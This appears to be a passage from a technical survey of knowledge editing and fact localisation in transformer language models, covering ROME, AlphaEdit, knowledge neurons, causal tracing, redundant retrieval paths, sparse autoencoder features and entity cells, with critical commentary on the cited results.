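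Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analyse the margin itself, for whole MLP layers. They show that an MLP's output is a sum over stored values, each weighted by how strongly its key overlaps with the key being looked up. Let K(k, k′) be this overlap, measured after the first part of the MLP has transformed both keys. The margin of fact i over a rival answer j then splits into two parts:

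signal = (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ × K(kᵢ, kᵢ)

cross-talk = the sum, over every other fact t, of (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ × K(kₜ, kᵢ)

Another fact does harm only if its key overlaps with kᵢ and its value also favours one of the two candidates. For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues construct an MLP in which the smallest margin among F facts is at least

1 − c√(F log F / (md))

where c is a constant. The signal contributes the 1 and the cross-talk contributes the rest. The margin stays positive as long as the number of weights, which is proportional to md, grows in line with F log F. No other design could scale better, because a record of which of F answers belongs to each of F keys takes about F log F bits. When keys or values cluster together, as they do in real language models, the cross-talk term grows and the layer needs more weights.

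A barely positive margin is too small for reliable recall inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues trained MLPs to store a set of facts and inserted them into a small transformer, where attention had to pick out the relevant key from among junk tokens. Attention delivered a slightly wrong version of the key, and more junk tokens increased the error. The MLP alone stored every fact as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the transformer answered reliably only once that margin was well above zero. In a working model, an edit's leak and the noise from attention therefore both reduce the same margin.

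These results bear on whether a clean edit exists. Garcia and colleagues define capacity by whether an MLP of a given size can store every possible assignment of answers to keys. An MLP with enough capacity can therefore store a set of facts in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and nothing else has changed. The definition does not require the new weights to be close to the old ones, and in one experiment they edited facts by replacing the whole MLP layer. Their theory covers constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers, so it supports the possibility of clean edits more than it describes any trained language model.

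### Overlap between facts in real models

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the leak fraction p in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They extracted keys for 128 subjects from CounterFact and computed p for every pair of subjects. They found non-zero leaks in every layer of every model. The values centre on zero with a sharp peak and long tails, so most pairs hardly affect each other and a few affect each other strongly. Larger models in a family tended to have less overlap, and later layers of a model had more than earlier ones.

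Hu and colleagues compared the angles between keys in two Llama models before and after whitening, an adjustment based on C that makes the keys as a whole use all directions equally. The angles showed no particular tendency towards 90 degrees before whitening, but clustered around 90 degrees afterwards. Similarly, in the small example, the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre had an overlap of 0.6, but there was no leak between them once the edit used the right C.

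For some pairs, the leak is close to 100%. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit at that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also makes the model give French for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a leak of 1.00 in GPT-J, though they come from different companies.

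Hu and colleagues suggest that these pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge, but I think the names' shared endings are a simpler and more likely explanation. ROME takes its key from the last token of the name, and both surnames end in "ovsky", while both version numbers end in ".1". In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer, so the first MLP layer receives each token before attention has added any information from earlier tokens. Two names with the same last token therefore have the same key at that layer, and no edit there could separate them. An edit at a later layer, where the hidden state reflects the whole name, might separate them easily.

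Hu and colleagues conclude from their measurements that superposition is the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. Leaks do add up, so after many edits the output for an old fact has moved by the sum of all the corrections, each multiplied by its own p. But they count an edit as lossless only if output vectors stay exactly the same, and a model's answers can stay the same even when those vectors change. Their p also measures the leak under ROME's formula, and a different edit might leak less. The keys in these models have thousands of numbers, so an edit designed around only these 128 subjects could probably leave the outputs for nearly all of the other 127 completely unchanged, but this is harder in practice because each layer is involved in far more than 128 facts.

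### AlphaEdit's protected directions

ROME keeps the total leak small, while AlphaEdit tries to forbid leaks altogether. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from a matrix K₀ whose columns are the keys of knowledge to preserve, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. They look for directions that none of these keys use, which together form the null space. A projection matrix P removes everything else from an edit Δ, so that

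ΔPK₀ = 0 and therefore (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If this holds exactly, the layer's output for every preserved key stays the same, however large the edit is. Within the allowed directions, AlphaEdit then minimises the sum of three terms:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term makes the new keys K₁ return their new values V₁. The second, called regularisation, keeps the change to the weights small, and the third keeps that change from altering the values returned for Kₚ, the keys of earlier edits.

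In the three-landmark example, if the Louvre is the only fact to preserve, the unused direction is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the Louvre's key. An edit along that direction, scaled to take full effect at the Eiffel Tower, has the row vector (1, −0.75), which is the clean edit from before. If Notre-Dame must also be preserved, the two preserved keys span the whole plane. The null space then contains only the zero vector, so AlphaEdit could not make any edit.

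Real models are in the second situation. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so the preserved keys use every direction at least a little. Fang and colleagues get round this by computing the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure how heavily the keys use each direction, and treating any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as empty.

For the Louvre and Notre-Dame, the eigenvalues are 1.96 along (1, 1) and 0.04 along (1, −1). A cut-off between these two numbers allows an edit along (1, −1), which leaks −20% to the Louvre and +20% to Notre-Dame. That is slightly worse in total than ROME's −17% and +22%. With a cut-off above 1.96, both directions would count as empty, so the projection would do nothing. Without another safeguard, the leaks would return to 60% and 80%.

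AlphaEdit's default setting seems to be close to this last case. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen of a key's thousands of directions exceed the projection's cut-off on Llama-3-8B. When they switched off the projection but kept the regularisation, the scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity hardly changed over most of the range they tested. All three scores collapsed when they kept the projection but weakened the regularisation. Most of the protection therefore appears to come from the regularisation, which keeps the edit small.

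A lower cut-off protects more directions but weakens the edit. Yang and colleagues found that lowering it raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that if the key of the fact being edited lies largely in directions that existing keys use, the projection removes most of the edit along with its effect on other facts. No direction belongs only to the old facts, so protecting whole directions also blocks part of the new fact.

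AlphaEdit works better than the methods it was built to replace. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, and report an efficacy of 98.9% on CounterFact. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that writes many facts at once across several layers, reached 65.7%. Specificity fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's drop of more than 20 points is hard to reconcile with a proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged, unless the cut-off lets a lot through or the sample of 100,000 triples misses many of the keys that matter. Liu and colleagues measured the leak directly and found that it grew over 2,000 edits, often beyond MEMIT's. Since AlphaEdit still scores higher than MEMIT on specificity, the total size of the leak is evidently a poor predictor of how many answers change.

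Longer runs of edits are a harder test of the method. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* confirmed the results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

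Efficacy compares only two words, so guessing would score near 50%. The study suggests that the null space may have filled up by about 5,000 edits, but the figures fit that explanation badly. A key has 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J, so 5,000 new keys could not fill either space by themselves, and the smaller model should fail much earlier. A full space also would not empty as edits continue, yet GPT-J recovered almost completely. The study leaves open whether that recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

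*EvoEdit* (2025) describes a more gradual loss of capacity for new edits. AlphaEdit computes its projection once, before the first edit, so only the third term of the objective protects the keys of later edits. That term grows with every edit, and the update for each new fact becomes a compromise with more old ones. *EvoEdit* instead updates the projection as edits accumulate.

Liu and colleagues combine several of these remedies in BetaEdit. They restore the penalty on leaks to preserved keys, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary, and periodically recompute the projection to cover facts already edited. They report that the method still works after 10,000 edits on three models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. So for those two models at least, the collapse at 5,000 edits reflects AlphaEdit's limitations more than a limit on how many separate changes the weights can hold.

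## Whether a fact has one place in the network

ROME and its successors write each new fact into one layer or a few neighbouring ones. Their designers chose those layers because earlier experiments seemed to show that facts were stored there. If a fact is stored in one place, an edit can change that place and leave the rest of the network alone. If many layers share the fact, or the network stores several copies of it, changing one layer might hide the old fact without removing it.

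### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact. A neuron here is one of the numbers an MLP layer computes between its two matrices. They studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, and looked for the few that express a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin).

BERT fills in blanks, so they examined the neurons at the position of the blank. Each neuron got a score:

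score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's normal value, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is held at x, and P′ is the slope of P. In practice they raised the neuron from zero to a in 20 steps and averaged the slopes. The expression equals P(a) − P(0), so the score is how much the probability of the right answer falls when that neuron alone is set to zero.

A neuron can also score highly because of a prompt's grammar or a particular word in it. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine differently worded prompts per fact. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that reached at least a fifth of the top score, then kept only those that recurred in most of the prompts. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons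 to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. In ordinary web text, the neurons' mean activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object, and 0.019 on sentences chosen only for containing the subject.

The procedure produced some of these results. Dai and colleagues adjusted a cut-off until the average number of neurons lay between two and five, so 4.13 does not measure how many neurons a fact needs. They also selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the right answer, so the 29% drop is unsurprising. The small overlap between relations is better evidence, because the procedure did not force it. But facts with the same relation shared more than a quarter of their neurons, which suggests that some of these neurons are tied to the relation rather than the individual fact. And switching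 off all the neurons selected for a fact left the right answer with about 71% of its original probability, so most of the support for it came from outside those neurons.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, restored one hidden state at a time to its value from a normal run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

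Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also repeated the restoration while holding the token's MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring hidden states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so these early states seem to matter because of what later MLP layers do with them.

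ROME edits a middle MLP layer at the subject's last token because of these results. The knowledge neurons in BERT, however, were mostly in the top layers, at the blank. The two studies used different models and examined different tokens, so they may have identified different stages of recall.

Neither result implies that each fact has a layer reserved for it. Meng and colleagues suggested that the outputs of the middle MLP layers add up, and conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. On that view, a fact may be stored in one layer, but an editor could write its replacement into another just as well.

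### Edits work where tracing does not point

If tracing shows where a fact is, an edit should work best at the layer where the trace for that fact is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, the trace peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The researchers applied ROME at nine layers and measured how much the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

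At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the trace was stronger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding trace strength as a predictor raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect accounts for part of this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% figure probably reflects mostly the failure at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and on other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty to explain, but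 tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It did best on an artificial task in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, as tracing does.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing finds the hidden states that carry information about the answer during a run, but a change to the weights may take effect somewhere else. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

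The result removes one reason for thinking that facts have a particular place in the network, though it doesn't show that they have none. ROME succeeds almost as often at layer 21 or 25 as at layer 6, so its success at layer 6 doesn't confirm that the fact is stored there.

### Facts or patterns of words

A small group of neurons can affect an answer without holding the fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to English grammar. They tested which determiner BERT chose in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. They found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The method identified the plural neuron for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun.

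Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. Grammar allows "scattered" with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but writers mostly use it with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. They propose that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" that don't amount to knowledge.

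A network could have places for both facts and grammar, so finding grammar neurons with the same method doesn't settle whether a fact has one place. The weak effect of editing the neurons is a more serious problem for that idea, because it means the neurons influence the answer but the rest of the network usually determines it. Changing the determiner neurons reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

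Niu and colleagues also gave ROME two harder tests. After an edit changed a person's field of work, GPT-2 XL gave the matching occupation in only 52% of cases, for example "linguist" for someone now in linguistics. After an edit changed a country's capital, the model correctly answered the reversed question, which country the new capital belongs to, in about 25% of cases. The low score on reversed questions is weaker evidence against facts having a definite place, because a one-way connection of the kind Beckmann and Queloz describe can have a definite place and still not help the model answer them. The occupation failures are harder to explain this way because that test keeps the direction the same.

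*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the "knowledge neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small direct signals and store nothing. Balogh took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 prompts, and several neurons appeared for 16 to 19 of the prompts, whatever the fact. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. This is odd because the score is supposed to pick out neurons whose removal lowers that probability. Perhaps the neurons act differently as a group, or the ranking included neurons with large negative effects. The experiment covered only one layer of a small model and 20 prompts, so it is more useful as a warning about the method than as an account of where facts are stored.

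### Neurons that change with the wording

Dai and colleagues assumed that differently worded prompts for one fact share the neurons that express it, and discarded any neuron that the prompts did not share. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption by finding the neurons for each wording separately. Their consistency score for a fact is

(neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

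They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold, and repeated the test with three methods of finding neurons. All three methods classed 42% of the facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores themselves were low. With Dai and colleagues' method, even the consistent facts in Llama-3-8B averaged only 0.16, and the inconsistent ones averaged 0.03.

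In one example, the prompts "Suleiman I, who has the position of" and "Suleiman I, who holds the position of" activate largely the same neurons when the model produces "Shah". For the politician Christoph Ahlhaus, whose position was mayor, the same two wordings activate different neurons.

To check whether low overlap only meant that the methods pick neurons unreliably, Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons found for a single wording in Llama-3-8B. For inconsistent facts, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Picking neurons at random would not explain the gap for inconsistent facts. Erasing the neurons for every wording at once raised the score on other wordings to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

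Attention seems to determine which neurons activate. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the strongest attention scores, the neurons for the current wording became less active, while the activity of neurons tied to other wordings changed little. They conclude that these neurons correspond to a query rather than a fact.

That conclusion may hold for only part of the recall process. The two prompts about Ahlhaus are identical up to "who", and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every hidden state up to that point is also identical. Any difference between the neurons must arise after the name. The model could still look up Ahlhaus's attributes with one set of weights and then use different neurons for different verbs to turn those attributes into an answer.

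### Several paths to the same answer

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied this earlier stage by asking which layers have to process the subject's name before the model can give the right answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), and for each model they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

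The researchers use the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model completes with "German". They first find where processing of the name can stop. To do this, they "lock" the name by copying its hidden states after some layer into every higher layer, so that it receives no further processing. The path ends at the lowest layer where the model still answers "German" after locking, which is layer 9 in their illustration.

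The procedure then looks for layers it can skip on the way there. The researchers run a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and save its hidden states. An operation called "isolate" feeds Merkel's initial vectors directly into the first chosen layer and passes each chosen layer's output to the next. At the skipped layers, it puts Gates's hidden states in the position of the name. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

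The search for a path is greedy. From the initial vectors, it makes the longest jump that preserves the right answer, then repeats this from the layer it reaches. In the illustration, a jump to layer 5 produces "English", so the search jumps to layer 4 instead, and from there to layer 8. The resulting set of layers is enough to produce the answer, and according to Hochman and colleagues, every layer in it is necessary.

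To look for alternative paths, the researchers dropped the requirement that the path end by the layer found with lock, which let the search make longer jumps into the upper layers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean layer where it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
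| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean layer where it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths count the initial vectors as one step. Nearly all primary paths involve several layers, so a typical fact depends on more than one layer. The layer skipping mentioned in the paper's title occurs mainly in Qwen. In Llama, two thirds of the primary paths run through the lowest layers without skipping any.

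The last state on a path isn't always enough. When Hochman and colleagues copied it into all the higher layers and replaced the name's states in all the lower layers with Gates's, Llama failed on 44.5% of primary paths. In these cases, later tokens apparently also need to read the name's hidden states from layers along the path.

Some facts have further paths. The researchers joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one, and at least one hybrid path worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. They regard their count as a lower bound on the redundancy because a greedy search misses many combinations of layers.

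An alternative path is weaker evidence that a fact has more than one place than a second stored copy would be. Any path that differs from the primary one counts as alternative, so the two may share layers. The model also processes the prompt's other tokens normally, which might supply part of the answer. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues used Merkel's own earlier states instead of Gates's, the path lengths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, up from 13.93.

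Hochman and colleagues also caution that a model may not use these paths in normal operation. The paths might be left over from training. Even an unused path is a risk for anyone editing the model, though, because it might produce the old answer if an edit or an unusual prompt disrupts the normal route.

They offer an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If the name has to pass through several transformations, an edit can succeed by interfering with any necessary one, wherever the knowledge is stored. This explanation fits edits in the lower layers well. It fits ROME's success at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J less well if GPT-J resembles the two newer models, because in those models the name usually needs no further processing after the first third of the network. Late edits more likely work by overriding a finished result, as Hase and colleagues suggested.

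### What happens to the old fact

A change to one matrix can replace the old answer nearly every time, even if several paths lead to that answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) propose as an explanation that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without removing it.

They tested this with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix. Wherever the mask has a zero, it sets the edited weight to zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits to CounterFact facts, each with its own edited matrix. They trained it to make the model prefer the original object to the new one, remove no more than about 10% of the weights, and otherwise keep the output close to that of the unedited model. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in training.

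| Model | Weights removed | Original object preferred to the new one | Same top answer as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

Without the mask, the edited models ranked the original object above its replacement in less than 2% of cases. On ten kinds of relation that were absent from its training, the mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

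The same mask applies to every edit, so it cannot contain the original answers for facts outside its training data. If an edit makes the model output "krypton" as the element Marie Curie discovered, and the mask restores "radium", the information about radium must have survived in the weights, which means the edit did not overwrite the only copy of the fact.

To see how the edit changed the answer, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the new answer's score, about 35 times what it had added to the original answer's score before the edit. Attention in later layers contributed much more than usual, while the later MLP layers contributed about as much as before. The new answer averaged a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answer in the unedited model. With the mask applied, the increase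 in attention's contribution largely disappeared. Holmov and colleagues conclude that later layers attend too much to the edited signal, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output.

When the mask was already in place, the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98% to 38%. ROME evidently depends on the weights that the mask removes and usually fails to make the edit using the remaining ones.

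The evidence that the old fact survives is stronger than the evidence about attention. Attention normally carries an attribute from the subject to the end of the prompt, so any strong edit at the subject's last token should increase attention's measured contribution. That contribution can grow because the vector it carries is larger, even if the model attends to the same tokens as before.

It is also unclear what the mask removes. Only 18% of the deleted weights were among those that ROME had changed most, and a zero in the mask deletes a weight's original value along with any change from the edit. The mask may therefore work by removing weights that the edit depends on, while leaving most of the edit itself in the matrix. A simpler procedure, zeroing the 30% of weights that an edit changed most, reversed more than 90% of edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama. But this requires comparing the edited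 weights with the originals, while using the trained mask does not.

Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, so other kinds of edit might remove more of the old fact. For these two methods, a high efficacy score means that the new answer outranks the old one, which is often still available in the model.

### Features in place of neurons

Most of this evidence counts against a fact being stored in particular layers or individual neurons, but these may be the wrong units. Models can represent features as overlapping patterns across many neurons, which is called superposition, so a fact that looks scattered across neurons could involve only a few features.

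Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activity. It rewrites a vector x as a combination of a few directions from a long list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here f lists the strength of every feature and x̂ is the vector rebuilt from them. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero.

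*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared features with knowledge neurons in Google's Gemma-2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, removing the most active features for a fact reduced the probability of the right answer by about 85%, against 45% for removing knowledge neurons. The paper also tested how well another language model could predict when each feature or neuron would be active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.63 for features and 0.18 for neurons.

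The 85% figure overstates the advantage of features over neurons, because those features came from the full hidden state after an MLP layer. That state includes the contributions of all earlier layers, so removing part of it should do more damage than removing neurons in MLP layers. Features taken from inside the MLP layers are a fairer comparison, and removing them lowered the probability by 73%, still much more than removing neurons did.

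Erasing facts also worked better when it targeted features rather than neurons. Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to delete them by zeroing weights. The feature-based method succeeded on about 70% of reworded questions, compared with 25% for the neuron-based method. The models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after feature-based erasure, compared with 20% after neuron-based erasure. The failures on reworded questions therefore come partly from using neurons as the units.

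None of this shows that an individual fact has its own features. Chen and colleagues tested whether features respond selectively by mixing facts from five relations with other facts in varying proportions. As the share of facts from those relations grew, the features became more active, but the neurons hardly did. This result separates groups of relations, but Chen and colleagues did not run the test on individual facts, because each fact activates so few features that two facts could look separate by chance.

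*SCAN* (2026), which uses features to make edits, found that the features selected for a fact often include both some specific to the edit and others that represent broad categories shared by many facts. The specific ones were concentrated at the subject's last token, the position causal tracing also identified.

Some research also casts doubt on whether the features belong to the model at all. *MoRFI* (2026) cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found structure in networks with random weights, and in which interventions on features were unreliable. *SALVE* (2025) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". If they do, the features that make up a fact's place could depend on which autoencoder a researcher trained.

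Editing is also difficult because features describe a model's activity, while an edit changes its weights. If a fact is a connection between features, the editor has to find the weights that make the connection. Chen and colleagues map features back to weights with a rough reconstruction that they call suboptimal, and their method can erase a fact but not yet replace it with another.

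## How facts depend on the representation of their subject

If a fact is a connection between features, one end is usually the fact's subject. Editing the Eiffel Tower's location involves the same hidden state that the model uses to retrieve the tower's height, architect and age. Whether an edit can change only the location therefore depends on how that hidden state represents the other facts about the tower.

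### How attributes reach a name

In Geva and colleagues' account, early layers merge the tokens of a name, MLP layers add many attributes to the representation of its last token, and attention extracts the attribute that the relation specifies.

The attributes are mostly absent from the name's initial vectors. In GPT-2 XL, only about 4% of the 50 words ranked highest for the average of those vectors appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with nearly half in the upper layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last token of the name cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Most of the attributes therefore come from the weights of the early MLP layers.

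The researchers then converted each attention layer's contribution to the end of the prompt into a ranking of words. The model's answer ranked first in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% when they ran the same test on MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

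The weights of attention layers seem to supply part of the fact. An attention layer consists of several parallel units called heads. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the name's tokens to the answer, and some heads held hundreds of these links. The method is approximate because it applies the head to the name's initial tokens instead of the enriched hidden state that the head normally receives. Still, the result suggests that an edit to an MLP matrix changes only one of the components that produce an answer.

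### One map for many subjects

The extraction step is sometimes very simple. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replaced everything GPT-J does between the subject's hidden state s and the final hidden state o, which determines the answer, with a linear function:

o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector b is a constant, and β is a single number for the whole model that corrects W for being systematically too small. Each relation has its own W and b, which are the same for every subject, so the map for "plays the instrument" should give "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "tuba" for Carol Jantsch.

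Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including some linguistic and commonsense ones, on examples that the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the linear map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. For others, it failed almost completely. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched more than 6% of its answers. The maps did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, possibly because there are too many such names for one layer to encode linearly.

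A map can also show how to change an answer. To make GPT-J associate Miles Davis with the guitar, the researchers took the final hidden state o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and changed Davis's hidden state by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, the edit used an approximate inverse of W that leaves out directions with little effect on W's output. For a selection of relations, this worked about as well as replacing Davis's hidden state with Stevens's. The model therefore appears to use the directions that the map picks out.

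Where such a map exists, the network doesn't need to store (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet) as a separate item. The information specific to Davis is in s, and the information specific to the relation is in W, which all musicians share. Changing W would affect every musician, so an editor has to change s. Davis's other facts then stay the same only if the change to s doesn't affect the output of their maps.

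An edit can change the Eiffel Tower's location without changing its architect, even when the maps for the two relations overlap. The change to the tower's hidden state can raise the score of a new location and include a second component that cancels the effect on the architect. For the same reason, an edit to the tower's location could leave facts about the Louvre unchanged even though the two landmarks' keys overlapped.

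A real hidden state has thousands of numbers. In many cases, at least for relations with accurate maps, that probably leaves room for a change that alters one attribute without affecting the others, but ROME doesn't search for one.

### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for a single MLP neuron, more compact than a hidden state, that gives access to everything a model knows about one entity. They call it an entity cell, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person or thing.

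Dai and colleagues had searched for knowledge neurons by rewording one fact. Yona and colleagues kept the entity and varied the attribute, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name and standardised it against 399 generic prompts, which gives a value z. They ranked neurons by

score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

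so that a neuron scores highly if it is both strongly and steadily active across the prompts. The top neuron in the network becomes the candidate cell. They used only two prompts per entity, which makes the standard deviation a rough estimate.

The researchers applied this procedure to 200 popular entities in seven models and found the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the activity of Barack Obama's cell by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 entities. A negative multiplier pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction, which goes further than silencing the neuron. The test therefore shows that these cells strongly and selectively influence recall, but not that recall is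 impossible without them.

In the opposite test, Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity's hidden state, and activated one entity's cell. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions with the right cell active, and for 1.8% with another entity's cell or none. The researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, which inflates the result. But at least one of nine attempts with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at most 16% of the time, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

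The effects were weaker in other models. In the table, an activation counts as successful if it restored enough of the answer's normal probability and clearly outperformed the controls.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Successful activations among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

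The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, but the causal evidence was weaker in the successor model, Qwen3-8B. In OLMo, suppressing a cell also impaired recall about the control entity. The best evidence for MLP cells comes from a Qwen model, which is a little surprising because Choe and colleagues found that recall in this family relies more on attention. The two findings could both be right if attention assembles the name and a neuron then responds to it. Hochman and colleagues found redundant paths to many answers and could rarely detect an explicit state for the subject's identity, which is another reason not to assume that every entity has a cell.

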